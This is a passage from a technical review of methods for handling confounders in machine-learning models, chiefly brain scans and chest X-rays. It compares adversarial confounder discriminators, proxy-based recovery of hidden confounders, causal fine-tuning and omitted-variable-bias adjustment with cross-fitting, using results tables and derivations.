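| 160 | 0.488 | 0.543 | 45.0% | 26.8% |
| 240 | 0.488 | 0.382 | 43.5% | 27.8% |

At a batch size of 160, the predictions correlated more strongly with age after adversarial training than without any correction. This happened at only one of the four batch sizes, and the table gives no spread between runs, so it may be chance. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss because it occurred at every batch size. Vento and colleagues averaged accuracy over the four groups, so guessing would score 25%, and the adversarial network scored barely above that. Adversarial training did reduce the correlations with sex and site at all four batch sizes.

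Vento and colleagues blame the number of discriminators. The cause may instead be that diagnosis differed between the studies. One had no HIV patients, and another had no patients with impairment but without HIV. If the discriminators saw all the scans, a network that hid the site had to lose much of its ability to recognise the diagnosis. CF-Net had restricted its discriminator to one label, but Vento and colleagues don't mention doing this. A correlation of zero between predictions and age is also the wrong goal for their measure, because the three studies differed widely in age as well as diagnosis, so even perfect predictions would correlate with age.

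### New scanners, hospitals and years

Dinsdale and colleagues also trained on two of three datasets and tested on the third, using a scanner discriminator but no confounder discriminator. The table gives the error on the third dataset. Its middle column shows the effect of weighting each scanner equally in the label loss, which their method also does.

| Dataset left out | Ordinary | Ordinary, scanners weighted equally | Scanner discriminator |
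|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 5.71 years | 4.56 years | 3.38 years |
| OASIS | 4.45 years | 4.19 years | 4.07 years |
| Whitehall II | 4.71 years | 4.56 years | 4.60 years |

Half the improvement on UK Biobank came from the weighting. On the other two datasets, the discriminator added almost nothing. The 3.38-year error also needs checking, because the paper reports the same error and standard deviation for the network that had UK Biobank in its training data. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

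In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) report the broadest test of confounder discriminators at new sites. They built a model, MUCRAN, to detect Alzheimer's disease and trained it on 17,076 brain scans taken at Massachusetts General Hospital before 2019. They also trained it to hide eleven confounders, including age, sex, several scanner settings and whether the person was an inpatient or an outpatient. They report that early attempts to extend CF-Net to several confounders often collapsed in training.

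MUCRAN trains one network to predict the diagnosis and all the confounders from the representation, using their true values. The encoder is trained with the true diagnosis but with false confounder values that are identical for every patient, which pushes it to make patients look alike in age, sex and so on. Leming and colleagues compare the effect to training on balanced data, but a network trained on balanced data may keep age in the representation, while MUCRAN's encoder is trained to hide it even though age and Alzheimer's are related.

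They tested on later scans from the same hospital and on scans from other hospitals, with equal numbers of patients and controls of similar age. They trained ten copies of each network and also reported accuracy on the scans for which the averaged prediction was at least 90% certain. The numbers in brackets show how many scans passed this threshold.

| Test scans | Ordinary, all | MUCRAN, all | Ordinary, confident | MUCRAN, confident |
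|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, later years | 63.3% | 64.9% | 72.5% (160) | 84.6% (117) |
| Brigham and Women's, later years | 56.5% | 55.3% | 71.9% (64) | 90.3% (31) |
| Other hospitals, later years | 64.3% | 63.1% | 71.0% (62) | 81.0% (21) |
| All five test sets | 57.9% | 57.9% | 68.4% (1,238) | 79.2% (706) |

Across all scans, MUCRAN was no more accurate than the ordinary network. It was more accurate only on the confident predictions, and it kept fewer of those, 706 of 3,948 scans compared with the ordinary network's 1,238. Raising the ordinary network's confidence threshold until it also kept 706 scans would probably have narrowed the gap in accuracy. The 90.3% figure for Brigham and Women's comes from only 31 of 293 scans.

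A gain at a new hospital need not come from hiding confounders, as a second task shows. When the label was sex, MUCRAN reached 85.7% on all test scans and the ordinary network reached 81.7%. Leming and colleagues also trained a network to predict the confounders alongside the label, training its encoder to preserve them, and it reached 85.3%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the extra training signal, whether the encoder is trained to hide the confounders or preserve them.

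### Tests since 2025

All the experimental results so far date from 2023 or earlier and mostly involve small networks. Leming and colleagues found that larger standard architectures failed to converge under their adversarial training or performed worse, so these results provide little evidence about current models.

Lepekhin and Sharoff (2025), in *Domain_adaptation at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, applied adversarial training to XLM-RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, in a competition to recognise emotions in short texts. They trained on all the languages together, with a discriminator that predicted text length in one version and language in another. Scores are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1.

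Hiding text length raised the score in three of ten languages and lowered it in seven. The large gains came where the original model was very weak. The score rose from 0.105 to 0.332 in Algerian Arabic, from 0.197 to 0.380 in Hausa and from 0.367 to 0.518 in Amharic. In Algerian Arabic and Hausa, a logistic regression on short word sequences still did better, with 0.448 and 0.460. In Russian, hiding text length lowered the score from 0.796 to 0.726.

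Hiding the language improved the score in all nine languages with a reported result, by 0.02 to 0.07. Strict independence from language should have lowered the score, since 58% of the English training texts expressed fear and only 3% of the Chinese ones did. The single-layer discriminator may have weakened the language signal without removing it, which would fit the shrinking effect described above, but Lepekhin and Sharoff report no probe that would test this. They ran this version after the competition deadline. The test texts were in the same languages as the training texts, so the result doesn't show how the model would handle a new language.

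Müller and Berens (2026) make a broader comparison in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans, and reversed the correlation between label and confounder in the test data. In the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex. They tested a confounder discriminator with gradient reversal, oversampling of rare combinations of label and confounder, and methods that split the representation in two. In these methods, $z_1$ predicts the label, $z_2$ predicts the confounder, and a penalty discourages dependence between them.

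Two of the three penalties, distance correlation and mutual information, are zero only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent. The third, MMD, compares their distributions, so it would also be zero if $z_1$ and $z_2$ were identical for every patient. Even a correct measure of dependence has the problem that causes the 60% ceiling, because a perfect $z_1$ and a perfect $z_2$ are correlated if the label and the confounder are correlated.

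Müller and Berens found that the methods improved classification when the training correlation was strong. The best models combined oversampling with a change to the representation. They were more robust than oversampling alone and needed a similar amount of computing. This fits the argument about the target of invariance, because oversampling removes the correlation that makes strict independence so damaging. However, their test only reversed the correlation within the same datasets, so it doesn't cover the other ways a new hospital can differ.

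According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data from several sources, adversarial training to hide the data source can make a model less robust when spurious correlations change in the test data.

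## Methods for confounders that are not recorded

A confounder discriminator learns from examples whose confounder value is known. If neither hospital recorded the ward, the developer has to give the discriminator a substitute to predict, such as another entry in the patient's record or a grouping of the scans by appearance. The encoder then learns to hide the substitute. Any part of the confounder that the substitute doesn't capture can stay in the representation. If the substitute also reflects the disease, the encoder learns to discard evidence of the disease.

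A substitute can be wrong for many patients and still work. Suppose a certain billing code appears for 80% of intensive-care patients and 20% of the others, and that among patients in the same ward the code has nothing to do with the scan. Then

$$P(\text{code}\mid z)=0.2+0.6\,P(\text{intensive care}\mid z)$$

If $z$ doesn't help predict the code, the left side is the same for every $z$, so the probability of intensive care must be too. An encoder that hides the code completely therefore also hides the ward completely, although the noise gives the discriminator a weaker signal to learn from. The argument fails if hospitals also use the code when they treat the disease, because the encoder would then have to hide signs of the disease.

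Grouping the scans by appearance is riskier. In the two-hospital example, ward and disease agree for 180 of the 200 patients. If a grouping matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients, the developer therefore can't tell from the match rate whether it separates them by ward, or by disease with a 10% error rate.

### A confounder classifier without confounder labels

*Confounder Balancing in Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Pre-Trained Large Models Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes ADA-CBF, a method for adapting large pretrained models to new domains. The method uses one adversarial loss to train a pretrained feature extractor, a domain classifier and a confounder classifier together. Jiang and colleagues published a version in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2024 under the name CadaFT.

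They describe the confounder classifier as a plug-in component that works whether the confounder is measurable, partly measurable or unmeasurable. When the confounder is unmeasurable, the classifier still needs a target to predict, and the abstract doesn't specify one. The method's assumptions depend on the choice of target. A target taken from another variable would have to behave like the billing code, and a target computed from the model's own features could turn out to be the label.

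Jiang and colleagues also use "balancing" in a different sense. They write that the loss balances the confounder's distribution among the source and "unmeasured" domains, whereas confounder balancing usually means making the confounder independent of the label. Equal distributions across domains don't make a confounder harmless, since a ward that is equally common at both hospitals can still predict the disease. Training the encoder to make the confounder classifier fail could also remove the ward from the representation, but only if the classifier's target captures the ward.

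Jiang and colleagues claim that the method can "correctly identify confounders in domain-invariant features" and that it outperforms earlier adversarial methods, the image network ViT, and the 2023 general-purpose language models GPT-4 and LLaMA2. The abstract contains no accuracy figures, dataset names or ablations (tests that remove one component at a time), so readers can't check these claims from it. Beating GPT-4 would be weak evidence that the method handles confounding, because a model fine-tuned on labelled examples of a task can beat a general model thanks to those examples alone. A more informative test would compare the same pretrained model trained with and without the confounder classifier, on a domain where the confounder's link to the label has changed. No independent replication appears to have been published.

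### Topics inferred from the labels

In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) tried to identify a writer's native language from English text, ideally using grammar and style. Ordinary networks relied on topic instead, for example by treating a mention of Greece as evidence that the writer was Greek. Topic was a confounder that had not been recorded, so they built a substitute target from the training labels.

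For each word $w$ and native language $y$, they computed a log-odds score $lo(w,y)$, which is high if writers with that native language use the word unusually often. For Swedish speakers on the discussion site Reddit, the top words included "sweden", "stockholm" and "malmo". They then gave each text $x$ a set of topic proportions, with one topic per native language:

$$t_y(x)\;\propto\;\prod_i p(w_i\mid y),\qquad p(w\mid y)\;\propto\;\sigma\big(lo(w,y)\big)$$

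The function $\sigma$ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, and the product runs over the words in the text. This version assumes all languages are equally common in the data. A post full of Swedish place names gets nearly all its weight on the Swedish topic.

The discriminator, which Kumar and colleagues call an adversary, learns to predict these proportions from the representation, and a confusion loss trains the encoder to make the adversary's output uniform. At first they alternated between training one adversary and training the encoder. Each time the topics seemed to be gone from the representation, further training let the adversary recover them, because the encoder had only encoded them differently. They therefore trained a new adversary in every round, kept the old ones, and trained the encoder at each step against one picked at random.

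The target has a built-in conflict with the task. The topic proportions are themselves an estimate of the native language from the words in the text, so a good prediction of the language reveals a lot about them. Suppose there are $m$ languages, the top topic matches the true language for a share $a$ of the texts, and each topic comes top equally often. A prediction $\hat y$ that is independent of the top topic then matches it only $1/m$ of the time, so

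$$P(\hat y=y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}+(1-a)$$

With eleven languages and $a=0.7$, accuracy couldn't exceed 39%, so the method can be accurate only if the topics predict the language poorly or the encoder keeps some information about the topics.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two collections. The first contained essays by applicants to American universities from eleven native-language groups, each answering one of eight prompts. They left out each prompt in turn to test on an unseen topic. The second contained Reddit posts by writers from ten native-language groups. The networks trained on about 260,000 posts from forums about Europe, and the out-of-domain test used posts from unrelated forums. The table gives accuracy. LDA, a standard topic model, finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without using the labels.

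| Method | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, unseen prompt | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, other forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Log-odds topics, pool of adversaries | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
| LDA topics, pool of adversaries | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Log-odds topics, gradient reversal | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |

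On the essays, hiding the log-odds topics raised accuracy on unseen prompts by 2.1 points and barely lowered it on familiar ones. Gradient reversal with the same topics left accuracy barely above the roughly 9% expected from guessing. The choice of substitute also mattered, since hiding LDA topics lowered accuracy on unseen prompts by 8.2 points compared with ordinary training.

On Reddit, the method beat the other ways of hiding topics, but ordinary training did better than all of them, even on the unrelated forums. This is probably because place names remain useful there. Swedes presumably mention Sweden more often than other people do, even when the forum is about something else. When Kumar and colleagues masked the 20 words most associated with a language in the test posts, the ordinary network's accuracy on the unrelated forums fell from 25.7% to 21.0%. Topic was still linked to language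 on those forums, though less strongly, so a network that ignored topic lost useful information.

The adversarially trained encoder relied less on topical words. Masking the same 20 words on the European forums lowered the ordinary network's score by 19.7 points and the adversarially trained network's by 10.1. But Greece, Romania, France and Finland were still among the words that most affected its predictions, alongside words such as "the" and "of".

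Kumar and colleagues assume, without a theorem that identifies the confounder, that the words most strongly associated with a label reflect topic rather than style. The word lists mostly support this, but the German list includes "also" and the Polish list includes "imho" (in my humble opinion), which may well be habits of writing that the network was supposed to use as evidence. The same method would be a bad idea for chest X-rays, because the features most strongly associated with the diagnosis should include the lesion.

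### Recovering the confounder from a proxy

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, estimate the confounder so that the classifier can use it. If the confounder $c$ has a few distinct values, the best prediction is an average over them:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

These methods assume that the frequencies of the confounder $c$'s values change in a new setting, while the joint distribution of input and label at each value stays the same. Only $P(c\mid x)$ then needs updating. This approach has a different goal from invariance, and it applies whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

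The training data must contain a proxy $s$, such as the billing code. If the proxy is unrelated to the input once the confounder is known, then

$$P(s\mid x)=\sum_c P(s\mid c)\,P(c\mid x)$$

A network can learn the left side from the data, but neither factor on the right is known. Suppose the predicted probability of the billing code ranges from 20% to 80% across scans. The code might appear for 80% of intensive-care patients and 20% of the others, with some scans revealing the ward with certainty. Or the true rates might be 90% and 10%, with no scan making either ward more than 87.5% certain. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so a single proxy can't identify a hidden confounder without further assumptions.

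Prashant and colleagues make three:

1. The proxy is independent of the input given the confounder.
2. The matrix of probabilities $P(s\mid c)$ has as many independent rows as the confounder has values. The proxy therefore needs at least as many values as the confounder.
3. For every value of the confounder, some input makes that value at least $\eta$ probable, where $\eta$ is above one half.

They prove that any two models that satisfy these conditions and fit the observed data agree on $P(c\mid x)$, apart from the names of the values, up to an error of order

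$$\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta-1}$$

At $\eta=1$ the error is zero, which selects the first explanation in the billing example. At $\eta=0.9$ the fraction is 0.125. Prashant and colleagues argue that $\eta$ approaches 1 when the input has many features that each add information about the confounder. This is plausible when the confounder is intensive care, since a breathing tube in the image is nearly conclusive evidence of it.

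An encoder estimates $P(c\mid x)$, and a matrix converts this estimate into a prediction of the proxy. The training loss also penalises extreme proxy rates in the matrix, which favours rates of 80% and 20% over 90% and 10% if both fit the data. The classifier is a mixture of experts, one for each value of the confounder, that share all layers except the last. It weights the experts' outputs by $P(c\mid x)$.

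In a new setting, the method estimates the confounder's new frequencies from unlabelled inputs and updates the weights:

$$P_{\text{new}}(c\mid x)\;\propto\;P_{\text{train}}(c\mid x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(c)}{P_{\text{train}}(c)}$$

If half the training patients were in intensive care and a scan fit either ward equally well, the estimated probability that the scan came from intensive care would rise from 50% to 80% at a hospital where 80% of patients are in intensive care. The hospital needs to collect a batch of scans first, and the method can't handle a type of ward that was absent from the training data.

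The method also wouldn't fix the failure at the third hospital in the two-hospital example. It is designed for a hospital with a different mix of wards and assumes that the relationship between ward and disease stays the same, but that relationship is different at the third hospital.

If there is no proxy, data from several sources can replace it, and only one source needs labels. The domain label then serves as $s$, so the first assumption requires the hospital to affect the scan only through the confounder. Real hospitals badly violate this assumption. In Zech and colleagues' data, most image regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so the hidden variable that best explained the domain label would have been the hospital itself.

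#### Tests on census data

Prashant and colleagues first used synthetic data in which the rule linking input to label differed greatly between three values of the confounder. With a proxy for the confounder, their method reached 89.6% accuracy after the shift, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training and 46.7% for domain-adversarial training. The penalty on the matrix contributed 2.6 percentage points of their method's accuracy.

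They also used five prediction tasks from American census surveys. In the three tasks with a proxy, one group made up 95% of the training data and 5% of the test data. In the other two, they built the sources by mixing people from different states and tested on a population that was 90% Puerto Rican. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data.

| Task | Hidden confounder | Substitute | Ordinary | Domain-adversarial | Mixture of experts |
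|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Public insurance and independent living | 67.0% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Public health insurance | Age | Synthetic proxy | 77.6% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Long commute | State | Synthetic proxy | 55.2% | 55.9% | 65.8% |
| Income | State | Several sources | 80.5% | 77.3% | 88.3% |
| Same address as last year | State | Several sources | 75.5% | 75.0% | 75.8% |

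The method had the highest accuracy on every task, even though some of the other methods had more information. Invariant risk minimisation and two related methods received the true confounder values in training, and domain-adversarial training received the test inputs. On the last task, the lead was smaller than the spread between runs. On employment, one of the methods that received the confounder values came within 0.7 points.

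The design of these tests helps satisfy the assumptions. Two of the three proxies were synthetic, and mixing states to create the sources ensures that a source affects the inputs only through the state. Only the employment task has a real proxy, public insurance. The first assumption is doubtful there because public insurance probably depends not only on disability but also on education and occupation, which are both inputs. The gain of 3.9 points over ordinary training suggests that the method can tolerate some violation of the assumption.

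### Comparing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, use a single labelled dataset, without a proxy or data from several domains. They fine-tune BERT on it and keep a frozen copy of the original model, so each text has two representations, $r_0$ from the frozen copy and $r_1$ from the fine-tuned model. They treat the original model as a stand-in for a second domain because it learned from a much broader collection of text.

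Their causal graph contains a stable hidden variable $C$ that affects both representations and the label. Of the other hidden variables, one affects only $r_0$ and another only $r_1$, and a change of setting acts only through the second. Anything that the two representations have in common must then come from $C$. Training looks for it by computing a version of $C$ from each representation and minimising

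$$\big\|p(C\mid r_0)-p(C\mid r_1)\big\|^2-H\big(p(C\mid r_0)\big)-H\big(p(C\mid r_1)\big)$$

The first term makes the two versions agree. The entropy terms prevent the network from giving every text the same $C$, which would also produce agreement. The identification result comes from a 2021 theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues, which requires the representations to be invertible functions of the hidden variables.

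A separate component, $\Phi$, is meant to capture features that are sensitive to a shift. The network splits the text into ten parts, averages the word embeddings (BERT's lowest-level representation of each word) and passes the result through a small network. A hidden confounder can link $\Phi$ to the label, for example when one website's reviews are mostly positive and the website's name appears in them.

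The last step follows the front-door adjustment, a way to calculate a causal effect despite a hidden confounder. It applies when the whole effect passes through an intermediate variable and no further hidden variable links that intermediate variable to the cause or the outcome. Yu and colleagues assume that $C$ is such a variable for the effect of $\Phi$ on the label. Their prediction is

$$P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x))=\mathbb{E}_{\Phi'}\big[P(y\mid C,\Phi')\big]$$

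Here $C$ comes from the text in question and $\Phi'$ from texts in general. In practice, the method shuffles $\Phi$ among the texts in a batch 20 times and averages the predictions. Suppose the model predicts a 95% chance that a lukewarm review is positive when it uses low-level features from Amazon, and a 45% chance when it uses those from Yelp. If the two sites are equally common in the batch, the averaged prediction is 70% whichever site the review came from.

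#### Injected correlations

Yu and colleagues tested the method on Amazon and Yelp reviews, predicting whether each was positive. In one experiment they tied stop words such as "and" and "the" to the label, following Veitch and colleagues. In another they inserted strings resembling website names. The injected feature agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but in 10% of examples in the hardest test. The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) from that test, averaged over five runs. Weight averaging is a general technique that averages a network's weights over several points in training.

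| Method | Stop words, Yelp | Stop words, Amazon | Website names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.2 | 49.3 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 62.9 | 59.8 | 47.4 |
| Causal fine-tuning | 58.4 | 56.4 | 49.2 |
| Using $C$ alone | 57.8 | 53.4 | 42.3 |
| Using $C$ and $\Phi$ without the adjustment | 51.1 | 48.0 | 15.1 |

Causal fine-tuning clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but only with the adjustment. Without it, the network with website names did far worse than an ordinary one, because $\Phi$ gave the classifier direct access to the injected strings. Replacing the frozen model's representation with a second copy of the fine-tuned one lowered the score in the last column to 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning, so the method depends on the difference between the two models.

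Causal fine-tuning compares less favorably with weight averaging, which involves no causal assumptions and won both stop-word tests. When Yu and colleagues made the injected noise four or eight times as strong on the Amazon reviews, causal fine-tuning moved ahead by at most 1.3 points. The datasets were also small, with 5,000 training examples per class. Given enough data, ordinary fine-tuning became indistinguishable from causal fine-tuning on this task.

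The most doubtful assumption is that the pretrained and fine-tuned representations share only stable information. BERT had seen website names before fine-tuning, so both representations can contain them, and $C$ can too. The scores suggest that $C$ does contain them. If $C$ were free of the injected strings, a classifier that used only $C$ would score about the same however often the strings agreed with the label. It scored 91.1 when they agreed in 90% of test examples and 42.3 when they agreed in 10%. Yu and colleagues call $C$ a learned proxy rather than a recovered causal variable, and their injected correlations deliberately break some of the graph's assumptions. Chest X-rays would pose the same problem, because a pretrained image network may already represent breathing tubes. The graph would also need to change, because it has the input causing the label, while in an X-ray the disease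 causes the image.

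## Removing a confounder from predictions and adjusting for it

If the training data record the confounder, a developer can adjust for it instead of hiding it from the representation, by training the model with the confounder as an extra input and then averaging the predictions over the confounder's distribution. Statisticians routinely include confounders in regressions, because leaving out a variable that affects the outcome and correlates with the input causes omitted variable bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that networks trained only on images have the same bias, and that making their predictions uncorrelated with the confounder doesn't correct it.

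One example is predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse correlates with sex for social and behavioural reasons, and a network can often tell sex from a scan. It may therefore predict a higher risk for any male-looking brain, even one with no changes related to misuse.

### Omitted variable bias

Suppose the input $x$ and the confounder $c$ make separate contributions to the average label:

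$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,c]=\bar y+a(x)+b(c)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the overall average, and $a$ and $b$ each average zero. A network that receives only $x$ learns the average label at each $x$. Averaging the equation over the values of $c$ that occur with that $x$ gives

$$\hat a(x)=a(x)+\mathbb{E}[b(c)\mid x]$$

The second term is the omitted variable bias. The network's estimate of the image's effect includes the confounder's average contribution among patients with similar images. The bias is zero if the confounder has no effect of its own on the label, or if the image doesn't help predict that effect. More data doesn't reduce the bias, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

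A linear example makes the size of the bias easy to see. Let $c$ and $e$ be independent, normally distributed variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$x=c+e,\qquad y=x+c+\text{noise}$$

The true effect of $x$ has a slope of 1. Since $c$ and $e$ contribute equally to $x$, the best guess for $c$ given $x$ is $x/2$. A model without the confounder therefore learns $x+x/2=1.5x$, a slope that is 50% too large.

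### Subtracting the confounder afterwards

A developer can subtract from each of the trained model's predictions the average prediction for patients with the same confounder value. This requires knowing the confounder's value for every new patient. In the linear example, the average prediction at a given $c$ is $1.5c$, so subtracting it leaves $1.5x-1.5c=1.5e$.

The new prediction, $1.5e$, is uncorrelated with $c$, but its slope is still 50% too large. At a given $c$, the true effect of $x$ varies only through $e$, with a slope of 1.

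In general, Pfeuffer and colleagues split the input's effect into a mediated part, $\mathbb{E}[a(x)\mid c]$, which the confounder predicts, and a residual part, which it doesn't. Subtraction gives

$$\tilde a=\underbrace{a(x)-\mathbb{E}[a(x)\mid c]}_{\text{residual effect}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[b(c)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[b(c)\mid x]\,\big|\,c\big]}_{\text{remaining bias}}$$

The remaining bias measures how much the network's implicit estimate of $b(c)$ varies among patients with the same $c$. In simulations with artificial images, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that this bias persisted however much training data they used and grew with the strength of the confounder's effect.

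If the confounder can be identified exactly from the image, the guess is always right and doesn't vary among these patients, so no bias remains. Subtraction should therefore work better when the confounder is the hospital, which networks can identify almost perfectly, than when it is something an image shows only vaguely, such as how ill the patient is.

### Constraining the model during training

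Adversarial training aims for a predictor that never needs the patient's confounder value. Pfeuffer and colleagues analyse an ideal version of it, which minimises squared error among functions of $x$ whose average is the same at every value of the confounder:

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y-g(x))^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[g(x)\mid c]=0$$

In the linear example, a predictor $kx$ has average $kc$ at each $c$, so the constraint holds only if $k = 0$, which leaves no signal. Because the variables are normal, zero is the only function of $x$, linear or nonlinear, that satisfies the constraint.

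In general, the solution has no simple formula, but alternating two steps converges to it. The first step subtracts the average at each value of the confounder, as before. The result depends on $c$, so the second step replaces it with the best guess from $x$ alone. Starting from $1.5x$, the first step gives $1.5e$ and the second gives $0.75x$. The next round gives $0.375x$, and further rounds approach zero.

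Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that the constrained predictor differs from both the full effect $a(x)$ and the residual effect whenever the mediated part isn't zero. (The proof assumes that the image doesn't reveal the confounder exactly.) They describe this, too, as a failure to correct omitted variable bias, but the constraint's problem is a different one. Every predictor that satisfies it is uncorrelated with every function of $c$, including $b(c)$, so

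$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y)\,g(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,g(x)\big]$$

The solution would be the same if the confounder's own effect, $b(c)$, were zero, so none of that effect is left in the predictions. But the constraint also removes part of the input's true effect, $a(x)$, unless that effect has the same average at every value of the confounder. In that case, the solution is exactly $a(x)$.

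An image also gives an encoder more information than a single number does. Suppose the image contains a second measurement, $x'=c+u$, where $u$ has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. The difference $x-x'=e-u$ is then independent of $c$. The best constrained predictor is $(x-x')/2$, which recovers some of the signal but has only half the correct slope on $e$. The more precisely $x'$ measures the confounder, the closer this predictor gets to $e$.

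These results concern independence from the confounder across all patients, not independence within each label.

### Refitting the last layer

Pfeuffer and colleagues recommend estimating the two contributions together, but only in the network's last layer:

1. Split the training data in half and train an ordinary network on the first half.
2. Use this network to compute last-layer features for the second half.
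3. On the second half, fit a regression that predicts the label from the features and the confounder, with a penalty on large feature weights.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two models.
5. For a new patient, calculate the prediction at each possible value of the confounder and average the results, weighting each value by its frequency.

The last step is

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_c P(c)\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}[y\mid x,c]$$

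In the linear example, regression on both variables gives each a slope of 1. Since $c$ has mean zero, averaging the prediction over $c$ leaves $x$, which has the correct slope.

A network's features fit its own training examples too closely, which would bias a regression on those same examples. The regression therefore uses the other half of the data. Swapping the halves and repeating both stages, called cross-fitting, lets every example contribute to both.

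Training the whole network together with the confounder would be simpler, but a large network can reproduce the confounder's contribution on the training examples. Moving part of $b(c)$ into $a(x)$ then leaves the training predictions unchanged, so the data don't determine how much of each prediction belongs to each term. In the simulations, joint training needed larger samples than refitting to approach the correct effect.

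*Confounds in neuroimaging* objects that including confounders as features is "counterproductive", because they contain information that a prediction isn't supposed to use. This is a fair objection to a model that uses each patient's own confounder value. But after averaging predictions over the confounder, two patients with identical scans get the same prediction even if their ages differ. Including the confounder in the regression keeps its effect from being attributed to image features.

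With a yes-or-no label, the regression adds the contributions on the log-odds scale. Averaging over the confounder changes the probabilities but not how a fitted model ranks patients, so any improvement in AUC must come from the new weights on the image features.

### A test on brain scans

Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the method by predicting high alcohol consumption from UK Biobank brain scans, using 14,617 people for training and 4,505 for testing. They resampled the data so that consumption depended strongly on sex, the signal to detect. In one version of the training data, consumption also depended on age, the confounder. They resampled the test set to remove the association between consumption and age.

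| Training data and method | AUC on the test set without age confounding |
|---|---|
| Age unrelated to consumption, ordinary network | About 0.70 |
| Age confounded with consumption, ordinary network | About 0.62 |
| Age confounded with consumption, adjusted with cross-fitting | Close to 0.70, with a small gap remaining |

Adjustment recovered most of the loss only when the network and the new last layer were trained on different people. Splitting the data once, without swapping the halves, lowered AUC even when there was no confounding, because each stage had only half the examples. Cross-fitting made up for this drop. Splitting the data into three parts instead of two made the results vary less between runs.

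The experiment shows that adjustment can undo a known, artificial association in real images. It doesn't show that adjustment works better than balancing or adversarial training, because it compared adjusted networks only with the ordinary one. The signal was also easy to detect, since sex is much more visible in a brain scan than most diseases. The test subjects came from the same collection as the training data, so only the link with age changed.

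### When adjustment falls short

The method requires a record of the confounder, and it works less well when that record is noisy. Suppose the developer in the linear example has only $c+u$, where $u$ is measurement error with variance 1. The best guess for $c$ from this record and $x$ is one third of their sum. Adjusting for the record therefore lowers the slope on $x$ from 1.5 to 1.33, which removes only a third of the bias.

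Pfeuffer and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The remaining bias grew with the noise until it matched that of a network without adjustment, and larger samples didn't reduce it. *Dangers of residual confounding* describes what is probably a real case. Any two of cognitive ability, socioeconomic background and education were positively associated after adjustment for the third, and the paper attributes this mainly to measurement error.

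The method also assumes additivity. The confounder's effect can be curved, and a flexible regression can fit it, but the image's contribution to the prediction can't depend on the confounder. If the same brain change indicated heavy drinking in a young person and normal ageing in an old one, a single $a(x)$ would be wrong for both.

Refitting also can't separate effects that the network has merged into one feature. Suppose a network's only last-layer feature equals the size of a lesion plus the signal left by intensive care, and the label is the sum of the lesion's effect and the ward's. The feature then predicts the label perfectly, so regression gives it a weight of 1 and the recorded ward a weight of 0, and the predictions depend on the ward as much as before. Pfeuffer and colleagues found that the number of last-layer features made little difference unless there were too few.

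The more accurately an image shows the confounder, the harder it is to separate the effect of the image from that of the confounder. Refitting needed more data as the correlation between the two rose. When the image revealed the confounder perfectly, the estimate of the full effect failed to converge, though the residual effect could still be estimated. Adjusting for the hospital is therefore hardest where subtraction leaves the least bias.

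### Clinical notes from two institutions

For classification, the averaging formula is the back-door adjustment, which blocks back-door paths through a recorded confounder:

$$P(y\mid \mathrm{do}(x))=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

According to *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017), Landeiro and Culotta showed in 2016 that this formula, designed for estimating causal effects, can also make text classifiers robust to changes in the link between confounder and label.

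In the two-hospital example, a patient with the finding on the scan has a 97% chance of disease in intensive care and a 31% chance elsewhere. Half the patients are in each ward, so the adjusted probability is the average, 64%. Without the finding, the chances are 69% and 3%, which average to 36%. Predicting disease whenever the adjusted probability exceeds one half therefore means predicting it only when the finding is present, which is the same rule that balancing produced.

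The adjusted probabilities are too close to 50% for the third hospital, where the chance of disease is 80% with the finding and 20% without it. Averaging the log-odds over the wards would give exactly these figures. The adjustment formula describes an intervention on the input, but the disease causes the finding here, so changing the finding wouldn't change the disease. Adjustment can still give a useful ranking in such cases, but its output isn't necessarily a calibrated probability.

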